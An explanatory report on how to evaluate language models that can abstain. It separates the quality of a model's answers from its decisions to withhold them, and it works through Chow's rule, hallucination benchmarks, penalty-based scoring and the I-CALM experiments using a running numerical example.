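# Judging a model's answers separately from its decisions to abstain

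## What is a reject option, and what two parts does it divide a model into?

A reject option lets a predictive system withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. Engineers built early versions into machines that read printed characters, and researchers have since added them to image classifiers and to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Other names for the idea include selective prediction, selective classification and, for systems that answer questions, selective answering. A system with a reject option has two jobs, producing an answer and deciding whether to give it.

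A cheque-reading machine in a bank both reads digits and decides whether to accept its readings. For example, it may read a printed digit as most likely a 7. If the print is clean, the machine enters the 7 in the ledger. If the ink has run and the digit could almost as easily be a 1, the machine sends the cheque to a clerk, even though its best reading is still 7. In this report, the generator is the part of a system that produces the candidate answer (here, the 7), and the gate is the part that decides whether to give or withhold that answer.

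The generator and the gate can fail independently. If a machine misreads few digits but passes every misreading to the ledger, it needs a better gate. If it misreads many digits but sends nearly all of those to the clerk, its gate is fine and the bank should improve the generator.

The division is harder to see in a language model, because the same network can write "Canberra" or "I don't know" in reply to the same question. It still holds if producing a candidate answer and releasing it are different tasks, and performance on one can change while performance on the other stays the same, even when the gate is not a separate component.

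### Coverage, selective risk and a worked example

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) describes a classifier with a reject option as a pair of functions, (f, g). For an input x, the classifier f returns a prediction, and the selection function g returns 1 if the system should give that prediction or 0 if it should reject the input. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs.

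In practice g usually comes from a threshold and a confidence score, which is a number attached to each candidate answer. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard construction, which gives the answer if its score is at or above the threshold and abstains otherwise. The score does not have to be a probability, or even lie between 0 and 1. It only needs to rank the answers so that those more likely to be wrong get lower scores. Geifman and colleagues illustrate the effect of the threshold with a neural network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The network was wrong on about 29% of the test images when it classified all of them. Raising the threshold so that the same network classified only the highest-scoring half reduced the error rate to about 6%.

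As a running example, suppose we ask a language model 1,000 questions. If it had to answer all of them, it would get 600 right and 400 wrong. The best guesses it gives when it can't abstain are its forced answers. A gate then withholds 300 of the 1,000 answers, 240 of which would have been wrong.

| | Given | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right if forced | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong if forced | 160 | 240 | 400 |
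| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Selective risk is 160 out of 700, or 22.9%, compared with an error rate of 40% without the gate. The generator itself has not improved, since its forced answers still contain 400 mistakes. The gate also withholds 60 correct answers.

Whether 22.9% is a good result depends on what other gates could achieve with the same 300 rejections. A gate that rejected 300 answers at random would catch about 120 wrong ones and leave about 280 errors among the 700 answers given, a selective risk of about 40%. A perfect gate would reject 300 wrong answers and leave 100 errors, a selective risk of 14.3%. To eliminate all errors, even a perfect gate would have to withhold 400 answers, reducing coverage to 60%. The gate in the example catches 240 wrong answers, which is two-thirds of the way from the random gate's 120 to the perfect gate's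 300.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out where to set the threshold for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on bank documents. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) gives the solution, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analyzes the trade-off between errors and rejections more fully. Ashok Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

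The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t points, and an error earns nothing, where t lies between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the candidate answer is right. Giving the answer earns 1 point with probability p and 0 points otherwise, so on average it earns p. Withholding it earns t for certain. The system should therefore answer only when

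p > t.

If p equals t, the two choices are worth the same. Chow's 1957 threshold is more general. It is the loss from an error minus the loss from a rejection, divided by the loss from an error minus the loss from a correct reading. With the payoffs above treated as negative losses, this fraction equals t.

The best candidate for the generator to offer is therefore the most probable one, whatever the value of t, and t affects only the gate. This separation depends on all errors being equally serious. Chow also treated the case where they are not, because registering a 4 as an asterisk may be a less serious mistake than registering it as a 9. In that case the most probable reading is not always the best one to give, so the seriousness of each error affects the generator's choice as well as the gate's.

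Other sources write the rule in different notation. Chow's 1970 paper uses t for the cost of a rejection, so its t equals 1 minus the t used here. Later papers often write that cost as c. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), for example, an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the best classifier rejects whenever its highest class probability is at most 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through c = 0.2, where the system should answer when p is above 0.8, and notes that once p is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A gate therefore only has to determine which side of the threshold p is on, not its exact value.

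The rule can also be written as a penalty for errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. (*Nature* published a later version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.) This scheme is equivalent to Chow's rule. Subtracting t from each of the original payoffs gives 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for an error. Dividing these by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which are the scheme's payoffs. Subtracting a constant from every payoff, or dividing them all by the same positive number, never changes which choice has the higher average payoff, so the threshold stays at t.

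If t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here by mistake.) A candidate answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. One with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. On the example's 1,000 questions, the model scores 600 − 400 × 3 = −600 if it answers everything and 540 − 160 × 3 = 60 if it uses the gate. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

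Chow's 1970 paper adds two results that help in reading such figures. The first is that rejecting answers usually removes fewer errors than the number of answers rejected, because some of those answers would have been right. In the example, 300 rejections remove 240 errors. The second is a limit on the error rate. If every accepted answer has a probability of at least t of being right, the error rate among accepted answers cannot exceed 1 − t. At t = 0.75 the limit is 25%, and the example's 22.9% falls below it. That does not prove that the gate follows the rule, because an average of 22.9% could easily include some answers that had a 50% chance of being right and should have been rejected.

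All of this assumes that p is known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow took the relevant probabilities as given, although they are usually unknown in real problems. It cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off. This is the main difficulty in applying the rule to language models. A gate may compare its estimate with t correctly and still withhold the wrong answers because the estimate is inaccurate.

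### From cheques to chatbots, and where the gate sits

In Chow's setting, after a reject, the machine scanned the document again or a person looked at it. Later work generalized the idea. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener put the theory in terms of risk and coverage in *On the foundations of noise-free selective classification*. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks and observed that any confidence score can be used to build a classifier with a reject option. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the idea from Chow through these papers to language models, where they treat the answering model as the predictor and its abstentions as the reject option.

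Chow's machine chose from a short list of characters and had a separate output for rejection. A language model produces free text, and "I don't know" is one of the texts it can produce, so a designer can put the gate in any of three places.

The oldest arrangement keeps the decision to abstain outside the model. The model writes an answer, a separate procedure gives it a confidence score, and the system withholds the answer if the score falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues stress that this is flexible because moving the threshold changes how cautious the system is without changing the model, so one model can serve both a trivia game and a hospital. An evaluator can also check the answers the system withholds, because the model has still written them.

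A gate can also be an instruction in the prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies to the model. Kalai and colleagues, for example, suggest stating the threshold and the penalty in the question itself. This takes no work to set up, but the model has to estimate its own reliability, compare that estimate with the stated threshold, and act on the comparison. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an early attempt by Wu and colleagues to train models on confidence targets stated in the prompt. The models failed to learn distinct behaviour for distinct targets. The 2026 paper offers a training method intended to do better, so the problem may have been the earlier method rather than the idea.

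Finally, developers can train the gate into the model itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a typical scheme, in which the model receives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Under Chow's rule, an error penalty of t/(1 − t) corresponds to a confidence threshold of t. A penalty of 1 therefore sets the threshold at 0.5, and a model that responded perfectly to these rewards would answer whenever it was more likely right than wrong. The user doesn't choose this threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* calls it a fixed risk preference, and Zhang and colleagues note that each model trained to abstain is tied to a single answer rate. The training may or may not also improve the model's judgement of when to answer.

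Real systems can combine these gates. A company might train a model to abstain, tell it in the prompt to be careful, and then filter its output with an outside threshold. That threshold can withhold more of what the model writes, but it cannot supply an answer the model never wrote.

### Three reasons to decline

A model may decline to answer for different reasons. It may be likely to get the answer wrong, as with the birthday of an obscure footballer, which somebody knows but the model probably does not. The question may be one that nobody can answer. Or the request may be forbidden, such as a request for help poisoning somebody.

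Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish safety refusal from epistemic abstention. Safety refusal is a model's response to a forbidden request, which it may refuse even when it is capable of complying. Epistemic abstention occurs when the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Here, "abstention" means withholding an answer because it may be wrong or cannot be known, and "refusal" means declining a request because it is harmful or forbidden. "I can't help with that" might be either, so an evaluator who counts every such reply as abstention will credit the gate for refusals that have nothing to do with doubt.

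Chow's rule cannot account for refusing a forbidden request, whatever the value of t. The model should decline such a request even if p is 0.99, because the objection is to giving the answer at all, not to its chance of being wrong.

The unanswerable questions in the datasets that Lim and colleagues use include questions about a passage that lacks the needed evidence, mathematical problems with no possible solution, and questions with a false premise, such as one that asks in which year Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real-world questions are "inherently unanswerable", whatever the model's size or ability to search and reason.

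They are a special case for measuring gates, though. No answer that accepts the question as posed can be right, so p is 0 and the gate should abstain at any threshold above 0. Abstaining on these questions cannot lose a right answer, whereas it lost 60 in the example of the 1,000 questions. A gate could do well on a test made up largely of such questions by recognising their form, even if it could not tell the generator's good answers from its bad ones. Most of what follows therefore concerns ordinary questions, which have a right answer that the model may or may not give.

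## Why does a single score confuse a better model with a more cautious one?

When a model can abstain, each question leads to a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. To rank models by a single score, an evaluator has to combine the counts of these three outcomes, and the scoring formula determines how much an abstention is worth, often without anyone stating that value.

### What each score gives for an abstention

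Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. Accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, gives an abstention 0, the same as an error. The share of wrong answers counts only errors against the model, so an abstention is worth 1, the same as a right answer. The net score, right answers minus wrong answers, puts an abstention halfway between the two, at 0.5. In Chow's rule, these three scores correspond to setting t at 0, 1 and 0.5.

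Accuracy on attempted questions, which is 1 minus selective risk, ignores abstentions. Withholding an answer raises this score whenever that answer was less likely to be right than the average answer given. On a 1,000-question test, a model could score 100% by answering only the question it was surest of.

The table applies these scores, and a fifth measure explained below, to the 1,000-question example. The last column gives the results for a gate that withholds 300 answers at random.

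| | No gate | The example's gate | 300 withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / withheld | 600 / 400 / 0 | 540 / 160 / 300 | 420 / 280 / 300 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 54% | 42% |
| Share of wrong answers | 40% | 16% | 28% |
| Net score (per 100 questions) | 20 | 38 | 14 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 77.1% | 60% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 100% | 35% | 48% |

The generator is the same in all three columns, but accuracy drops from 60% to 54% with the example's gate, even though that gate removes four wrong answers for every right one. The share of wrong answers has the opposite fault, because it improves even when answers are withheld at random, falling from 40% to 28%. A developer who reported a drop of that size might have done nothing more than withhold answers at random.

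The net score does better here, since random withholding lowers it from 20 to 14 and the real gate raises it to 38. But this depends on the generator's accuracy. An answer withheld at random would have been worth 0.6 on average, and the abstention that replaces it is worth t, so random withholding raises the score whenever t is greater than the generator's accuracy. With t at 0.5, random withholding lowers the score of a model that is right 60% of the time. A model that is right only 40% of the time would improve its net score from −20 to −14 by abstaining on a random 30% of the questions.

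Accuracy on attempted questions is the only one of the four scores that random withholding leaves unchanged. But a model with no gate and a generator that gets 771 of the 1,000 questions right would also score 77.1%, so a rise from 60% to 77.1% could come from a better generator or a better gate.

### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

In this literature, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes a measure of hallucination that can be compared across many models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which consists of 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model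 grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" counts as partially correct.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four groups, the benchmark's main score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

which is the net score again. Its hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a),

or wrong answers divided by all replies that are not right. Jackson and colleagues interpret this as the likelihood that the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. In the example, the rate is 400/400 = 100% without a gate, 280/580 = 48% with random withholding and 160/460 = 35% with the real gate.

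The ordering is sensible, but a gate with no information about which answers are correct could achieve more than half of the improvement from 100% to 35%. The hallucination rate is even odder at the extremes, where a model that answered every question and got one in a thousand wrong would have a rate of 100%, while a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%.

The rate also depends on the generator, even when the gate behaves the same way. The example's gate withholds 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Behind a generator that gets 900 questions right instead of 600, the system gives 810 right answers and 40 wrong ones, for a rate of 40/190 = 21%. Behind a generator that gets only 300 right, the same gate has a rate of 38%. Random withholding behind the 900-right generator yields 19%, which is better than the real gate's rate behind the original generator.

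The hallucination rate also does not penalize the system for withholding right answers. The formula puts all 300 withheld answers in the denominator as if they were all wrong, although 60 of them were right. Suppose the gate withheld another 60 right answers and caught no more wrong ones. The system would then give 480 right answers and 160 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would fall from 35% to 160/520 = 31% even though the gate had become worse.

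In the latest results, the most accurate model does not have the lowest hallucination rate. On the revised question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, first in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between those figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. About 21% of its replies were not right, so its hallucination rate must be between 50% and 65%, allowing for rounding. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%.

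Other published figures limit how high Argon's accuracy can be. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the revised questions in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best net score of the models it had measured, including Argon, at 48. Since Argon's hallucination rate is 4%, a net score of 48 or less means an accuracy of about 50% or less. Argon therefore gives very few wrong answers but gets at most about half of the questions right, whereas Fable 5.2 gets nearly four-fifths right and makes several times as many errors.

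Tiny models also did well on the original questions. In September 2026, the one-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues suggests why abstaining might be easier for small models. A model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, but one with a little Māori has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. A low hallucination rate may therefore mean that the decision to abstain was easier, and it does not require much knowledge.

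The net score can hide changes of this kind completely. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. The net score stayed level because right and wrong answers had each risen by 1.8 percentage points, with wrong answers going from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Fable 5.1 may have more knowledge than Fable 5, but the published figures would be the same if its knowledge were unchanged and it had begun answering some questions that Fable 5 abstained on, getting half of them right.

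A model's benchmark score can also improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the net score. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. They regard this as rare in practice, since even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions. The top models now score well above 0, so a model that always abstained would no longer rank near them.

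Artificial Analysis now counts the two measures separately in its overall Intelligence Index. According to its methodology page, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Reporting them separately helps a reader, but adding them together again confuses a better model with a more cautious one. Out of those 15 points, the example's model would get 6.0 with no gate, 8.7 with its real gate and 6.8 with random withholding, so withholding answers at random still raises its score. A model that never answered would get 5 points, more than a model that answered everything and got 40% right.

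### Why accuracy makes guessing the dominant strategy

In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that when models are graded on accuracy, answering is a dominant strategy, meaning that it beats abstaining whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They assume a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including every way of abstaining. Some answer is right and the number of possible answers is finite, so the test-taker must think at least one of them has some chance of being right. Giving that answer earns more on average than the 0 points for abstaining. A model that has no idea of somebody's birthday should therefore name a date, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

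One example is a pair of OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no instructions about scoring, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher even though it made nearly four times as many errors. An earlier run, which OpenAI published in 2025, shows the same pattern with somewhat different figures.

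Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. So GPT-5-mini had the slightly better generator, and the first comparison had measured its tendency to abstain. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right, so its earlier abstentions were justified.

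Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine included multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The exception, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale, and it gives only a little credit for abstaining. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, which could include an honest "I don't know", scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

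Humanity's Last Exam reports how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model could get every question wrong and have no calibration error if it gave 0% confidence to each answer. The user would still receive only false answers, even though the model could have used that confidence to withhold them all.

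They conclude from this survey that developers, who choose training data and methods partly by benchmark scores, end up selecting models that guess. The proof and the survey establish that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's guessing it causes. GPT-5-mini is some evidence that developers can resist it, since OpenAI released the model despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA. Still, a developer who adds a gate to a model that had none, without changing the generator, can't raise accuracy and will lower it if the gate withholds even one right answer.

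### Putting the penalty in the question

A penalty for wrong answers would remove the incentive to guess on every question, but somebody has to choose its size, and the right size depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. An undisclosed penalty of 1 point for each error sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which is too strict for the acronym and too lenient for the lift. If a model abstains at the wrong level of confidence because the penalty is undisclosed, its score looks the same as if it had used poor judgement.

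Stating the scoring scheme in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, removes that uncertainty. An evaluator can also ask the same questions under several schemes and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty for errors rises. Existing benchmarks could keep their questions and add a line of instructions. When the penalty is 0, that line is an instruction to guess, and the score is ordinary accuracy on forced answers.

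To test whether this changes what developers would have reason to adopt, Kalai and colleagues ran a case study on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple consistency check to each. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The researchers scored the models with and without the check, first with the rubric unstated and then with it stated. The arrows show the effect of adding the check.

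| | Accuracy, rubric unstated | Net score, rubric unstated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

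When the rubric was unstated, the check lowered every model's accuracy but also removed many errors. The share of errors is the first column minus the second. For GPT-5, the share of wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, while the share of right answers fell by 7 points. Random withholding would have removed right and wrong answers in nearly equal numbers, so the check improved the gate even though accuracy fell. The net score rose for all four models.

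Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest case of a model whose caution looks like ignorance. Its accuracy without the check was 12 points below GPT-5's when the prompt didn't say how errors would count. The gap shrank to 4 points when the prompt told both models to guess, because Opus then gave answers it had been withholding, and some of them were right.

The small gains in the column for models told to guess are real, but they come from choosing between answers. In that condition, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which improves the generator. They count the gains as evidence that the check helps under an open rubric even with no penalty, but withholding answers cannot raise accuracy when abstentions get no credit.

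The study also used stated thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for an error. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, and the check again improved their scores. Without the check, all four models scored below 0 at both penalties, which is worse than the 0 a model would get by always abstaining.

A score well below 0 is more informative than most single scores, because a weak generator can't explain it. A weak generator with a good gate would abstain nearly always and finish at or slightly above 0. The low score means that the model gave many answers that weren't worth the stated risk. The score doesn't show whether the model overestimated its chances or failed to act on the threshold. Later tests of stated thresholds address that question.

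Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their table is a poor guide to which model is best, because they ran each model at its default settings and didn't equalize costs. They also note that sorting replies into right, wrong and withheld leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1843, but check". And they point out that a test with an unstated rubric is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how its answer will be scored.

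### When one number is enough

A single score is still useful for choosing which system to deploy, because ranking the candidates requires a common scale. If the person choosing knows how much worse an error is than an abstention, the penalised score provides that scale and includes everything about the three counts that matters to the decision. A user who receives fewer wrong answers doesn't care whether the improvement came from the generator or the gate.

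A buyer has to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers before choosing between Fable 5.2 and Argon, because further testing can't settle which is better without that decision. Suppose that Argon's accuracy is at its ceiling, so that it gets about 50% of the questions right and 2% wrong, while Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and 12% wrong. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, Fable leads by 67 to 48. The two tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about three times the credit for a right one, and Argon leads at higher penalties. If Argon's accuracy is below the ceiling, the penalty has to be higher before it overtakes Fable.

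Even the reward for random withholding is correct on these terms. At a penalty of 3, the example's model scores −600 with no gate and −420 with 300 answers withheld at random. An average answer earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model's owner is better off with fewer answers, even if the withheld ones are chosen at random. But the higher score doesn't show that the random gate separates good answers from bad.

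A penalised score cannot be used to decide what to fix. The example's system gives 540 right answers and 160 wrong ones and withholds 300. A second system could have a generator that would get about 771 of the 1,000 questions right and a gate that withholds 300 answers at random. It would also give about 540 right answers and 160 wrong ones, so both systems would have the same accuracy, net score and hallucination rate, and the same penalised score at every penalty.

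The two systems differ in the answers they withhold, of which 60 would have been right in the first and about 231 in the second. Their owners should therefore do quite different things. Removing the gate for a trivia game, where errors carry no penalty, would raise the number of right answers to 600 in the first system and 771 in the second. A perfect gate that still withheld 300 answers would leave the first system with 100 errors and the second with none.

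## How can answers that were withheld be scored?

To tell those two systems apart, an evaluator has to obtain and score the answers they withheld. This is easy when a gate outside the model decides what to withhold, because the model has already written every answer. When the model itself replies "I don't know", the evaluator has to get it to guess before there is an answer to grade.

### Making the model guess

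*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores withheld answers with a two-stage protocol. In the first stage, the model answers each question or abstains. In the second, it has to give its best guess on every question where it abstained. The evaluator then has one candidate answer per question, either from the first stage or forced in the second. The evaluator grades all the candidates to score the generator, which produces the answers, and checks which ones the model withheld in the first stage to score the gate, which decides when to abstain.

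The error capture rate is the share of wrong candidates that the gate withheld. Correct-answer retention is the share of right candidates that it gave. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives J, a statistic that W. J. Youden introduced in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. In the running example, the gate withheld 240 of the 400 wrong answers and gave 540 of the 600 right ones, so its error capture rate is 0.60, its correct-answer retention is 0.90, and

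J = 0.60 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.50.

The table compares it with other gates behind the same generator.

| | Example's gate | 300 withheld at random | Perfect gate, 300 withheld | Everything withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error capture rate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Correct-answer retention | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| J | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

J is also the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, which in the example is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Random withholding removes the same share of both on average, so its average J is 0 at any coverage. The system from the last section with 771 right answers and a random gate therefore has an average J of 0, compared with 0.50 for the example's system.

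A better generator doesn't raise J by itself. The gate in the example has a J of 0.50 whether the generator answers 300 questions correctly or 900, whereas the hallucination rate changed with the generator.

J depends on how often the gate abstains, because it falls to 0 when the gate withholds everything or nothing. It also doesn't reflect how serious an error is, so a buyer still needs a penalised score to choose between systems.

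### The I-CALM experiment

I-CALM is also the name of the prompt that Zong and colleagues designed to improve abstention. Their main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects, and three models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. They compared I-CALM with four simpler arrangements:

- a plain request to answer the question;
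- permission to say "I don't know";
- a request for a confidence score with each answer, after which the researchers kept only the highest-scoring answers;
- for Llama only, a similar cut-off based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer.

The I-CALM prompt asks for a confidence score too, and adds five general principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." It also tells the model that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. This is more than 0.4 only if p is above 0.7, so the implied threshold is 0.7. The researchers set the coverage of the two cut-off methods equal to I-CALM's, a precaution explained in the next section.

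| | Coverage | Selective risk | Error capture rate | Correct-answer retention | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | | | | | |
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 0.050 | 0.994 | 0.044 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.877 | 0.468 | 0.345 |
| Confidence cut-off | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.660 | 0.822 | 0.482 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.636 | 0.808 | 0.444 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | | | | | |
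| Plain question | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.306 |
| Confidence cut-off | 70.6% | 33.0% | 0.476 | 0.852 | 0.328 |
| I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.380 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | | |
| Plain question | 96.3% | 68.3% | 0.051 | 0.997 | 0.048 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 0.2% | 12.1% | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Confidence cut-off | 44.7% | 57.1% | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.275 |
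| Word-probability cut-off | 44.7% | 60.5% | 0.601 | 0.547 | 0.148 |
| I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.685 | 0.805 | 0.490 |

GPT-5 mini had its lowest selective risk, 22%, when it was allowed to say "I don't know", but it also withheld many correct answers. Out of every 1,000 questions, it could get about 483 right when forced to answer, and it gave only 226 of those answers when allowed to abstain. With the same permission, Llama answered only about 30 of the 14,267 questions, so it withheld practically all of its wrong answers but was useless. The instruction doesn't specify how doubtful a model should be before it abstains, and these models responded to it very differently.

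GPT-5 mini's J was lower under this instruction because it abstained so often, not because it was worse at choosing which answers to withhold. At 29% coverage, even a perfect gate would have a J of only 0.60, because it would have to withhold many right answers. The instruction reached 57% of that maximum, and I-CALM reached 56% of the 0.79 maximum at its own coverage. The instruction is a poor gate for someone who wants as many right answers as possible, but it does better than I-CALM under the payoffs in the I-CALM prompt, earning 0.45 points per question against 0.34.

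All three models would have earned more under the I-CALM prompt by always abstaining, which pays 0.4 points per question. Chow's limit on the error rate implies that a threshold of 0.7 should keep selective risk to 30% or less, but all three models exceeded 30%. The prompt changed which answers the models gave, but they still did not follow the threshold it implied. In a variant without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the payoff for abstaining to 40 points, so that no answer could be worth giving. GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of its right answers.

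The plain confidence cut-off did better than I-CALM on GPT-5 mini. At the same coverage, its selective risk was 3 points lower and its J was 0.482 against 0.444. It also did better on SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of questions, where its J was 0.225 against 0.108. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves J on PopQA by 28.7% on average over the best method at matched coverage. That figure averages a fall of 8% for GPT-5 mini, a rise of 16% for Gemini and a rise of 78% for Llama. A developer whose model already gives informative confidence scores may therefore gain nothing from the longer prompt.

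### How often are forced answers right?

Forced answers also allow a simpler test of a gate. If a model's abstentions had nothing to do with its reliability, the answers it withheld would be right about as often as the answers it gave. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, ran this test on a system that searches Wikipedia and then answers from the passages it finds. In training, the answering part earned a reward for replying "unknown" when the search had not found enough evidence. Afterwards, the researchers forced it to answer the questions on which it had abstained, using a prompt that no longer offered "unknown" as a reply.

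Averaged over seven sets of questions, the model Qwen3-8B got 10.9% of its forced answers right, compared with 53.8% of the answers it had chosen to give. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 12.9% of its forced answers right and 47.7% of the others. Both models showed a large gap on every set, so the abstentions were clearly not random.

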